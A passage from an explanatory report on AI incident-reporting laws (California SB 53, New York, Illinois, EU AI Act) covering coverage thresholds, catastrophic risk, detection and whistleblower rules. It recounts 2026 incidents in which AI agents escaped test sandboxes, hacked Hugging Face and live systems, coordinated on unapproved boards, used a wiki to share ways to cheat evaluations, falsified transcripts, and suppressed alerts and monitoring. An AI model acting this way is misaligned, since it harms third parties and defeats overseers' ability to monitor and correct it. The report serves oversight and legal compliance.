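# Critical safety incident reporting duties for frontier AI developers

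## The reporting laws and the developers they cover

An incident reporting duty is a legal obligation to tell a public authority when a specified kind of event has happened. Airlines, drug manufacturers and nuclear plant operators have had such duties for decades. Lawmakers have now extended them to the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Four laws contain such a duty: California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act), Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), and the European Union's AI Act (Article 55).

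A developer must determine whether an event fits a legal definition and, if it does, report it to the right authority on time. Not every bug or harmful answer has to be reported. In California, the authority is the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). The three states call a reportable event a "critical safety incident". An event qualifies if it meets any one of four tests, three of which require that harm has already occurred. The EU term is "serious incident".

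The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) gives two reasons for incident reporting in its opening findings. Under paragraph (i), reporting lets the state monitor the effects of AI after its release. Under paragraph (m), public authorities need to learn promptly of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety" so that they can monitor, assess and respond if a model turns out to have dangerous capabilities. Monitoring effects over time requires many reports of comparable quality, and a week's delay does little harm, whereas responding to an emergency requires one report quickly, even if half the facts are missing.

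Findings impose no duties, but they matter when a definition is unclear, because section 5 of SB 53 directs courts to construe the act liberally to carry out its purposes. New York's legislature copied paragraph (m) almost word for word into the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, keeping monitoring but leaving out assessing and responding. The Illinois act has no findings.

| Law | Signed | Reporting duty applies from | Who must report |
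| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53 (California) | 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | Every frontier developer |
| RAISE Act (New York) | December 2025; amended version 27 March 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Every frontier developer |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | 6 July 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Every frontier developer |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | 13 June 2024 | 2 August 2025 | Providers of models with systemic risk |

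An incident in 2026 can therefore trigger a mandatory report under these laws only in California or the EU. As an exception to the EU date, providers that put a model on the European market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to make it comply.

Section 15(c) of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a frontier developer to report any critical safety incident from 1 January 2027, when the act as a whole takes effect. Several of the state's other requirements start later. Large developers there do not have to publish a safety framework or hire an auditor until 2028.

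### From SB 1047 to a common state model

California's first attempt, SB 1047, went well beyond reporting. The 2024 bill by State Senator Scott Wiener applied to models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million to train. It would have set up a state Board of Frontier Models, required developers to undergo outside audits and to be able to shut a dangerous model down completely, and banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The bill's history appears in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for the hearing of 11 September 2025.

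Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also wanted regulation based on evidence about what AI systems can do, but he accepted that the state should act before a catastrophe.

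Newsom then convened a working group led by three academics and policy experts, Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes. Its report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* by Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), came out that June and recommended a hybrid system in which developers must report incidents and users may choose to. The group also warned that an "adverse event" is hard to define clearly and that governments may lack the resources to monitor the reports they receive, according to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025).

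SB 53, also by Wiener, adopted the hybrid approach, in which frontier developers must report critical safety incidents and any member of the public may, but Cal OES has to review only the developers' reports. The legislature narrowed the bill considerably before passing it. By the committee's account, the amendments addressed opponents' concerns by dropping outside audits, excluding models below the computing threshold and raising the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million. They also limited some categories of critical safety incident to events that actually result in harm. The high bar for a reportable incident in California, which causes most of the difficulty in applying the law, was therefore at least partly a late concession.

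New York's law originally differed from California's but now largely follows it. The 2025 bill covered developers that had spent more than $5 million on computing for a single frontier model and more than $100 million on computing in total. It centered on "critical harm", defined as death or serious injury to at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and in March 2026 she signed the amended version, which replaced the whole article. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amendments removed the spending tests, replaced "critical harm" with "catastrophic risk", and adopted California's definition of a frontier model nearly verbatim. New York kept a shorter reporting deadline than California's.

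In July 2026, Illinois became the third state to enact a frontier AI safety law, after California and New York. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes all three acts as using "the same core regulatory template". A developer that has determined whether California's law covers it has therefore answered most of the same question for New York and Illinois.

No federal statute has displaced these laws. Cooley reported in March 2026 that the White House was urging Congress to override state AI legislation, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. The federal executive order on frontier models creates only a voluntary regime. It sets no computing threshold and leaves that decision to the director of the National Security Agency, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

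### Who has to report

Coverage under the state laws depends first on the model. A *foundation model* is an AI model that is trained on broad data, produces general-purpose output and can be adapted to a wide range of tasks. It is a *frontier model* if its training used more than 10^26 computational operations, including the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification.

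A training-compute threshold is a rough proxy for danger, but developers can calculate the number, usually before training begins. The California working group thought training compute might be the most attractive basis for a threshold and cautioned against relying on company characteristics such as headcount, which could miss important developers. But Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, point to models from the Chinese company DeepSeek that fall below the threshold, although US government testing found them far more vulnerable to hijacking than comparable American models. They add that more efficient training methods could produce more capable and riskier models below the same 10^26 threshold.

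Crowell & Moring count only a handful of models above the threshold today and cite projections of about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. If those projections are roughly right, the duty will cover many more models even if the law doesn't change. From 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must also recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, though only the legislature can change them.

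A *frontier developer* is anyone who has trained or started to train a frontier model. In California and New York, the developer need only intend to use the required computing power, so it can become a frontier developer on the first day of a training run. No court has decided whether the reporting duty covers an incident that happens partway through the run, before the computing power used reaches 10^26 operations. The duty covers incidents that pertain to the developer's "frontier models", and the definition of a frontier model depends on the computing power its training used. On a strict reading, the model is not yet a frontier model at that point. The better reading is probably that it is, because the legislature wrote of a person who has "initiated the training of, a frontier model" and evidently thought a model could be one while still in training.

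A company that slightly fine-tunes someone else's frontier model is another borderline case. California's definition depends on the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use", which suggests that a light modification does not make the modifier a frontier developer. New York's law uses identical wording, but Cooley still advises companies that fine-tune or retrain frontier models to check whether that law applies to them. Such a check is more necessary in Illinois, where the definition omits the quoted words.

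A *large frontier developer* is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, are controlled by it, or share a controlling owner with it. SB 53 places some duties only on large frontier developers, including publishing a safety framework and sending the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

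Size does not decide who must report an incident. Section 22757.13(c) puts that duty on "a frontier developer", with no revenue test. Readers can easily pick up the opposite impression, because good commentary contains it: Singer and Phillips-Robins describe incident reporting as a requirement on large frontier developers. The statute is clear, though, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also read the bill as covering any developer of a frontier model. New York and Illinois use the same formula. (The civil penalty for failing to report is another matter, since in all three states it reaches only large developers.)

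Suppose a company spends 8×10^25 operations on pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from an enormous body of text. It then spends 3×10^25 on reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards the model for good results. Pre-training alone leaves the model short of the line. The law counts both stages:

8×10^25 + 3×10^25 = 11×10^25 = 1.1×10^26

The model is a frontier model because it exceeds the threshold by ten per cent. If the company planned both stages from the outset, it became a frontier developer when it began pre-training. If it decided on reinforcement learning only after pre-training, it became one when it began the reinforcement learning.

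If the company earned $400 million last year and an affiliate earned another $200 million, their combined revenue of $600 million makes the company a large frontier developer. Without the affiliate's revenue, it would not be a large developer, but it would still have to report any critical safety incident involving this model. California and Illinois encourage but do not require reports of incidents involving its smaller models, those trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

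New York's law applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, and it exempts academic research at accredited New York colleges and universities. California's act has no express territorial limit, but Cooley notes that the state's courts generally presume that state laws do not apply to conduct elsewhere. Crowell & Moring interprets the state laws as covering any developer whose models are accessible to users in the three states, which in practice means every major developer in the world.

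In the EU, Article 55 applies to providers, the companies that develop a general-purpose model with *systemic risk* and put it on the European market. A model has systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to have such capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The company in the example would have passed the EU threshold an eighth of the way through pre-training, and its revenue would not have affected whether it was covered.

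The European threshold is also less rigid. A provider can argue that a model above it should not get the label, and the European Commission can apply the label to a model below it. In a passage that the California committee quotes, the working group listed some of the factors the Commission may weigh, such as training data size, benchmark performance and whether the model has at least 10,000 registered business users. A panel of scientists can also alert the regulator to a model below the threshold that they think should have the label. A model trained with 3×10^25 operations may fall under the EU duty even though none of the three states requires its developer to report anything about it.

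### Catastrophic risk

Two of the four tests for a critical safety incident depend on a further term, *catastrophic risk*, and the three states define it in the same way. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model, whether in developing, storing, using or deploying it, will materially contribute to harm above a certain size. The harm is large enough if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or if it costs more than $1 billion in damaged or lost property. It must arise from a single incident, and in that incident the model must be doing one of three things:

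1. giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
2. carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision;
3. evading the control of its developer or its user.

Deaths and serious injuries are counted together, and the total must be more than 50 people, so 20 deaths and 31 serious injuries are enough. The casualty and property thresholds are alternatives and can't be combined, so an accident that seriously injures 45 people and destroys $900 million of property meets neither. The words "single incident" are harder to apply. The statutes don't define them, so it is unclear whether a model that defrauds thousands of people of $1.5 billion over several months has caused one incident or thousands. The answer decides whether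 the threshold is met.

The list of conduct probably excludes some attacks that cause great damage. Suppose criminals use a frontier model to break into a bank's systems, directing it at each step, and cause $2 billion of damage. However large the loss, the event probably falls outside the definition, because it involves no weapon of mass destruction, the criminals supervise the model, and the model does what its user wants. A developer could still face a dispute over whose oversight counts as "meaningful", since the laws do not specify whether it must come from the developer, the user or someone else. If the model had run the same attack by itself, the second item on the list would plainly cover it.

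The definition has three exclusions. The first is for risk from information that is already publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. A textbook counts as such a source, but a rival company's chatbot does not. This exclusion reflects the working group's advice to look at marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds to what people could already do with tools such as a search engine. The second exclusion is for lawful activity of the federal government. The third is for harm that a model causes in combination with other software, if the model did not contribute materially to the harm. It adds little, because the main definition already requires material contribution.

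Under a separate provision, a loss in the value of equity does not count as damage to or loss of property. "Property" otherwise includes intangible property, so data and software should count as well as buildings and machines. If an autonomous cyberattack destroys $300 million of equipment and data, and the victim's market value then falls by $2 billion, only the $300 million counts toward the $1 billion threshold.

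## How incidents come to light

SB 53 counts its reporting deadline from the day a developer discovers a critical safety incident, so a developer that never notices an incident doesn't have to report it. Incidents can be hard to notice. The main incidents of 2026 involved *agents*, AI models that use tools such as a web browser or a command line to work through long tasks with little supervision. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in one July test. No security team could watch that many directly.

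A developer can look for incidents in two ways. Automated monitoring checks agents' actions as they happen and either alerts staff or blocks the action. Log review examines *transcripts*, the saved records of an agent's actions and written reasoning. Monitoring is faster, but it catches only what its designers built it to detect. Reviewers can search the same logs again once they know what to look for, though by then the damage may have occurred months earlier.

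When a developer does not discover an incident itself, it depends on someone else. The victim of an intrusion sees the damage but may not know whose model caused it. Outside researchers can find the traces that agents leave on public websites. Employees know what happened inside the company but may fear losing their jobs if they speak up. Members of the public may notice odd behavior without recognizing its source.

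### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems, in an environment it had tried to cut off from the internet. Agents got out, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of the live systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. They were looking for information that would help them pass the test. METR found that about 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages on a board that OpenAI had not approved, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

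Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asked whether its own data was affected. According to OpenAI's August technical report, an alert on 19 July led OpenAI staff to agents misbehaving inside the company's research systems. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials while responding to the intrusion. OpenAI publicly disclosed the connection on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026).

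That announcement prompted Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which a Claude model entered a real organization's systems during a hacking exercise built by an outside partner. The model's instructions stated that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In the most serious case, the model reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's live data. In another, it published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour, until the package registry's security software removed it. Neither of the two organizations that Anthropic had managed to reach by the end of July had noticed anything.

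Anthropic later found a fourth case, from January. On 4 August the UK government's AI Security Institute, which evaluates AI models, reported another incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorized actions on the live internet during the institute's testing. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains.

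Outsiders also discovered the German wiki incident. In May and June 2026, OpenAI's agents made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a largely dormant site for programmers, according to *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* (Stanciuc, 2026). They used the pages to exchange tips on cheating in tasks OpenAI was using to assess them. When a moderator started deleting pages in June, the agents set up backups. Two researchers, Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd, discovered the activity in late August while looking for signs of unauthorized agents. Their evidence, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco*, was that about half of the usernames seemed to refer to OpenAI and that server logs pointed to Microsoft cloud infrastructure that OpenAI sometimes uses.

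OpenAI acknowledged the activity on 5 September, the day after Reuters reported it. Some people at the company had known for weeks, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges ‘wiki incident’, need for more transparency around unintended AI behaviour* (2026). Unnamed employees told Reuters that executives had pressed them to keep quiet, according to Nolan's *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* (2026). OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation. It did not say when it had learned of the wiki, so it is unclear whether the company or the two researchers found the activity first.

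Much less is known about a case in Australia. California's Attorney General sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the company's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June 2026. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the complaint also cites incidents involving software repositories, and that OpenAI told the state it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

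In the table, "not stated" means that the accounts cited here give no date or name.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer found it | Who found it | When an authority was told | When the public was told |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI agents and Hugging Face | 11–13 July 2026 | 20 July | Hugging Face detected the intrusion; OpenAI traced it to its agents | Not stated | 16 July (Hugging Face); 21 July (OpenAI) |
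| Claude models and three organizations | From April 2026 | 24 July | Anthropic, in a log review | Not stated | 30 July |
| Claude model, fourth incident | January 2026 | August | Anthropic, while collecting transcripts for METR | Not stated | After 31 August |
| OpenAI agents and DseWiki | May and June 2026 | Not disclosed; weeks before 4 September, by Reuters' account | Two outside researchers, in late August; OpenAI staff, date unknown | European Commission, by 7 September; exact date not disclosed | 4 September (Reuters) |
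| OpenAI models and Australian government websites | June 2026 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | By 16 November |

OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion nine days after the break-in began and told the public one day later. OpenAI would have discovered the misbehavior inside its research systems through its own alert, but it needed Hugging Face's help to confirm the link to the break-in.

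Anthropic took far longer to notice. The earliest of the three incidents it announced in July dates from April, so between 85 and 114 days passed before the company found it. Anthropic then contacted the affected organizations within three days and told the public within six. The January incident went unnoticed for at least 182 days and perhaps as many as 242. Reuters reported on the wiki between 96 and 126 days after the first edits in May. Outsiders don't know when OpenAI learned of the activity, so they can't tell how long the company knew about it without disclosing it.

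The table lists almost no reports to authorities. OpenAI's account of its initial response to the Hugging Face incident mentions contact with a software supplier, outside advisers and Hugging Face itself. Anthropic's July post mentions its evaluation partner, the affected organizations and the package registry. Neither company mentions a report to a public authority, but either may have made one that was not disclosed. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law, and the European Commission did not confirm that it had a report about the wiki until the press had exposed the incident. Whether any of these events met a legal definition of a reportable incident is a separate question.

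### What a search of old logs can find

Anthropic's review is the best-documented example of a developer looking for incidents it did not know about. The company began on 23 July with 141,006 evaluation runs in which a model could have reached the internet. It halted all its cyber evaluations that day, after the first suspicious transcripts turned up, and identified the three incidents the next day. They involved six runs, four of them against the same organization:

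6 ÷ 141,006 ≈ 0.004 per cent, or one run in 23,501

Spot checks are of little use when incidents are this rare. Someone who read 1,000 of these runs at random would have had about a 4 per cent chance of finding any of the six. A company that wants to find such incidents has to search everything, which in practice means having AI models do most of the reading.

The search was also incomplete. Anthropic had used an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts quickly, and the agent missed a batch that contained the January incident. Staff noticed the gap in August while assembling transcripts for an independent investigation by METR. Without that investigation, the company might have gone on believing that there were only three incidents.

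Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from tests and training that had nothing to do with hacking. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts (just under 2 per cent), which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. Finding all four is only weak evidence that the search works, because Anthropic already understood those cases. The first scan looked only for internet access, so it could have missed a model that deceived staff or disabled a control without going online.

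A developer may find an incident quickly but take longer to understand it. In July, Anthropic described the three incidents as closer to operational failures than to model failures, saying the models had treated real targets as part of a simulation. After a longer analysis, it withdrew that explanation and concluded that the models had tended to dismiss strong evidence that they were on the real internet and had been reckless in pursuing their tasks. The difference can affect a developer's decision about whether to report, because one of the tests for a critical safety incident depends on deception by the model.

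### Monitoring before and after July 2026

OpenAI's monitoring raised alarms before the attack on Hugging Face. By 26 May agents in training had gained internet access they were not supposed to have, and around that time an internal team saw an agent using an unapproved message board. On 27 June a security tool flagged agents scanning the research network. Responders traced the scanning to a cyber evaluation, and the on-call staff advised there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after heavy agent activity knocked out a shared internal service, responders discovered that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. They shut the service down and made some repairs. Cyber testing resumed on 7 July, and agents were on the public internet again the next day.

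These warnings came about 55, 23 and 15 days before OpenAI linked its agents to the intrusion. The intrusion had not yet happened, but the warnings showed agents doing the kind of thing that later led to it. Nobody connected the warnings. OpenAI's technical report acknowledges that the message board's existence and significance were "not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". The company adds that, with hindsight, some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports more bluntly that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

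OpenAI had also left off the safeguards it uses in its public products so that the tests could measure its models' full hacking ability. When it later ran its automatic review system on records from the incident, it found that the system would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. OpenAI has also admitted that it did not monitor its agents in ways its own researchers considered important, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

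To measure a model's full hacking ability, a developer has to switch off filters that would make the model refuse, but it can leave on a monitor that only watches and alerts staff. Anthropic wrote after its own incidents that real-time monitoring of evaluation logs would have helped reveal the open internet connection sooner.

METR did not assess OpenAI's monitoring, because its terms of engagement excluded the company's investigation and its plans for repairs. It did find that agents had researched ways to falsify their own transcripts, which is a problem for anyone who relies on logs. In roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts METR examined, agents had succeeded at some point, always on a small scale, in making the record show a different command from the one they had run. After OpenAI's July announcement, METR also urged AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the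 most serious ones in depth, preferably with independent researchers doing or reviewing the work, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

More monitoring would help, but monitors can also fail. Anthropic tested several of its newer monitors against its own incidents. Those that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behavior, but another kind, which reads a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the malicious package. The model's reasoning repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation, so the monitor classed its actions as having no real consequences. According to the Attorney General's complaint, as described in Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI reported in early October that agents working inside the company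 were able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

### What SB 53 requires of a developer's framework

California's SB 53 addresses detection in a single line. Section 22757.12(a)(8) requires a large frontier developer's published safety framework to describe how the company approaches "identifying and responding to critical safety incidents". The law does not itself require any particular monitoring, such as watching agents in real time, keeping transcripts for a minimum period or searching them at set intervals.

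The framework must also describe the internal governance practices that ensure the company carries out its procedures. It must cover catastrophic risk from the company's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. None of these requirements apply to smaller frontier developers.

The framework matters because a large developer must comply with what it publishes. If a company promises to review the transcripts of every cyber evaluation within seven days and then leaves them unread for three months, it has broken the law, even if the transcripts contain nothing alarming. A company that promises only "appropriate monitoring" could do the same and probably face no consequences, so the law gives companies a reason to be vague. A company can also change a specific promise if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

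A company may redact details that would, for example, help an attacker get around its monitoring. It must then describe, as far as it safely can, what kind of information it removed and why, and it must keep the full text for five years.

Readers can judge a framework against the events of 2026. The agents that entered Hugging Face and used the wiki were being tested or trained, as were the Claude models, so monitoring only released products would have missed them. Anthropic's incidents took place in environments that a partner had built, so it matters whether the framework covers contractors. OpenAI's alerts reached people who did not understand their significance, so a good framework should state who receives an alert, who can stop a test and when they must tell senior management.

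Both companies have announced improvements on some of these points. OpenAI plans to monitor its models' written reasoning more widely and to centralize its incident response. Anthropic has set requirements that outside partners must meet before they run unreleased models without cyber safeguards. Such a promise becomes binding under the framework rule only if the company writes it into its framework.

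### Channels for outsiders and employees

SB 53 gives outsiders two ways to report an incident. They can contact the developer, since frontier developers of any size must publish a short report with each new frontier model that includes a way to reach the company. They can also report directly to Cal OES. Neither channel helps someone who doesn't recognize what they are seeing. The moderator of the German wiki was deleting the agents' pages in June, but it took two researchers who were searching for rogue agents to explain publicly where the pages came from.

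Employees are better placed, and SB 53 added protections for some of them to California's Labor Code. A *covered employee* is one who is responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not retaliate against such an employee, or use a contract or policy to silence them, for disclosing either of two things:

- that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk;
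- that the developer has violated SB 53's rules for frontier developers, for instance by failing to report an incident.

The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the information shows one of these. They may report it to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem, and they may use the Attorney General's existing whistleblower hotline. The list does not include Cal OES, the office that receives developers' incident reports, so an employee who warns it about a danger that involves no violation of the law may lack protection.

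It is unclear which employees SB 53 protects. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that a broad reading could include anyone who works on information security, while a narrow one might include only part of a safety team. It considers the broad reading more likely to cover most staff whose work relates to safety. California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, still protects other employees when they report a violation of the law, including SB 53, but not when they report a danger that breaks no law. Contractors generally have neither protection, although AI companies often use them to test models for dangerous behavior.

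Large frontier developers must also let covered employees report the same two kinds of problem anonymously through an internal process. The company must give the person who made the report monthly updates on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses. If the OpenAI team that saw the message board in May had reported its concerns this way, the company would have had up to three months to share them with its leadership, which is too slow to stop an attack in July. The process is better suited to problems that managers already know about and are ignoring.

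An employee who sues over retaliation only has to show that their disclosure contributed to the company's action against them. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway. A court can order the company to stop retaliating and award the employee's legal fees. But according to LawAI, the civil fine is at most $10,000 per violation, compared with up to $1 million for other violations of SB 53. LawAI doubts that this would deter a large frontier developer.

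An employee may use the anonymous process on a good-faith belief, but the ban on retaliation requires reasonable cause. LawAI points out that an employee who reports honestly on weak evidence, and whose name then leaks, may have no claim under the new provisions.

Suppose an engineer who handles safety incidents learns that her company's agents have taken over a small website, and her managers tell her to keep quiet. She can use the anonymous process if she honestly believes that the takeover points to a catastrophic danger or a violation of SB 53. She is protected in going to the Attorney General only if she has reasonable cause for that belief, which may be hard to show if nobody was hurt and the company had no duty to report the event. If she goes to a journalist, as OpenAI's employees did over the wiki, SB 53's employee provisions do not protect her, because they do not list the press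 as a recipient.

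## Deciding whether an event is reportable in California, New York and Illinois

Once a developer has found an incident, it has to decide whether the law requires a report. In section 22757.11(d) of SB 53, the California Legislature listed four alternative tests for a critical safety incident. They are easier to work with under short names:

1. The *weights test*: someone accesses, changes or copies out a frontier model's weights without authorization, and a person dies or suffers bodily injury as a result.
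2. The *catastrophic-harm test*: a catastrophic risk materializes and harm results.
3. The *loss-of-control test*: loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. The *deception test*: a frontier model uses deception against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to bring out such behavior, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

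The quickest way to classify an event is to start with the harm it caused. If it caused none, only the deception test can apply. If it damaged property but hurt no one, the catastrophic-harm test may also apply. The weights test and the loss-of-control test can apply only if someone was injured or killed.

The incident must also pertain to one of the developer's own frontier models, so a company does not have to report an accident with a rival's model. Cal OES's web page on these reports, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, refers readers to the text of the act for more information. Developers therefore have to work mainly from that text, which is unclear in several places.

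### Unauthorized access to model weights

The weights test has three elements: unauthorized access, modification or copying; the weights of a frontier model; and a resulting death or bodily injury. The unauthorized act can be committed by an employee or an outside hacker. Elsewhere, SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they secure unreleased weights against "internal or external parties". The test does not require a human culprit, so a model that copied its own weights to an outside server without permission would satisfy the first element. If a developer publishes its weights for anyone to download, the downloads are authorized, and later misuse of a copy does not meet the test.

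The weights test requires only "bodily injury" and sets no minimum number of victims, so a minor injury to one person, such as a broken wrist, would meet it. Financial loss alone would not meet it, however large. The definition of catastrophic risk, by contrast, requires "serious injury" to large numbers of people.

SB 53 does not specify how directly an injury must be connected to a theft to "result" from it. For example, thieves might sell a copy of the model to a buyer who uses it a year later to plan an assault. The developer may also have trouble proving that the attacker used the stolen copy. A theft that is not reportable when the developer discovers it can become reportable later, so the developer should keep the file open and watch for injuries.

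### Harm from a catastrophic risk

Suppose an unsupervised frontier model attacks the computers that run a port, causing $90 million of damage and no injuries before engineers stop it. Another week would have taken the damage past $1 billion. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes unsupervised cyberattacks, but the law does not make clear whether $90 million of actual harm is enough to make the incident reportable, or whether the harm itself must exceed the threshold of 50 people harmed or $1 billion in damage.

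The argument for requiring harm above the threshold starts from the word "materialization". A risk materializes when the feared outcome happens. Here that outcome is harm above the threshold, and the port attack did not cause that much harm.

The loss-of-control test, which requires death or bodily injury, supports the same reading. If any amount of harm were enough under the catastrophic-harm test, a model that escaped its developer's control and damaged some equipment could be reportable even if it hurt no one, and the injury requirement would lose much of its effect. A California State Assembly analysis of the bill adds a little support by describing catastrophic risks as those that "would result in more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage". But that passage explains which risks developers must assess in advance, and it leaves out serious injuries, so it is at best a loose summary.

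The opposing argument is that the test uses the word "harm" without a threshold. The legislature attached its numbers to the risk, which is a forecast of what a developer's activities could lead to, and a forecast can be sound even if the outcome turns out smaller. The full phrase, "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk", seems to treat the materialization and the harm as separate things. If materialization already meant a loss of over $1 billion, there would be little need to add that harm must result from it. On this reading, the risk materializes when the model carries out the attack, and the harm is whatever follows.

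The act's purposes also support this reading. In its findings, the legislature called for prompt information about emerging risks, and courts must construe the act liberally. If developers had to report autonomous attacks only after the damage passed $1 billion, the office would not learn about earlier, smaller attacks.

Requiring harm above the threshold is probably the better reading, because it gives "materialization" its ordinary meaning and preserves the injury requirement in the loss-of-control test. A developer could defend that position but could not be confident of winning. The dispute matters for events that cause only property damage and for those in which people die although the model did what its user wanted. Filing a report is the cautious choice when such an event comes anywhere near the threshold or could easily have crossed it.

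Even under the broader reading, not every crime involving a chatbot would be reportable. The developer would still have to find a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident of a listed kind would cause harm above the threshold.

### Loss of control

Loss of control ordinarily means that a model acts outside the direction of the people responsible for it. SB 53 uses the phrase without defining it. In the bill's findings, the legislature warns of danger from "malicious uses and malfunctions" and gives hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as examples. Hacking and biological attacks are malicious uses, so the legislature presumably thought of loss of control as a malfunction.

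The definition of catastrophic risk, which includes a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", also helps in interpreting the loss-of-control test. Evasion requires some action by the model, but control can be lost without it, for example when an agent gets stuck in a loop and staff find that the stop command doesn't work. Since the legislature chose different words in the two places, a court would probably not require evasion under the loss-of-control test. The phrase "developer *or user*" also suggests that the relevant control need not be the developer's.

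The phrase "loss of control" could cover too much. For example, a chatbot might recommend a dose of medicine despite its developer's instruction never to do so, and a user who follows the advice might end up in hospital. The model would have acted outside its developer's direction, and someone would have been injured. If that is a loss of control, so are many ordinary product failures, and Cal OES would receive reports of events far removed from the dangers described in the act's findings. The statute does not settle the question, but a more workable reading would count an event only if the people responsible were unable, at least for a time, to direct or stop the model.

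Causation can also be uncertain. If an agent that has escaped its developer's control shuts down a hospital's scheduling system and a patient dies after a delayed operation, the developer has to judge whether the shutdown caused the death or the patient would have died anyway.

Disputes over the phrase have made little practical difference so far, because the injury requirement has settled whether events qualify. According to NPR, California says OpenAI admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but none of those events would meet this test unless someone was hurt.

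### Deception of the developer

The deception test is the only one that an event can meet without causing harm. But it has more conditions than any other test, and an event must satisfy all of them.

The model must use *deceptive techniques*, such as making a false log entry, giving a file a misleading name or lying to staff. Openly switching off a monitor is disobedient but may not be deceptive. Suppressing an alert is closer to deception, because staff see no alert and conclude that nothing is wrong. This distinction could matter for OpenAI. According to California's complaint, the company reported in October that agents inside it could suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

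The deception must be directed *against the frontier developer*. If a bank runs a frontier model in its own offices and the model falsifies records to fool the bank's security staff, the test does not cover the deception, even though the danger may be the same. The incident would be reportable only if the model was also deceiving the developer.

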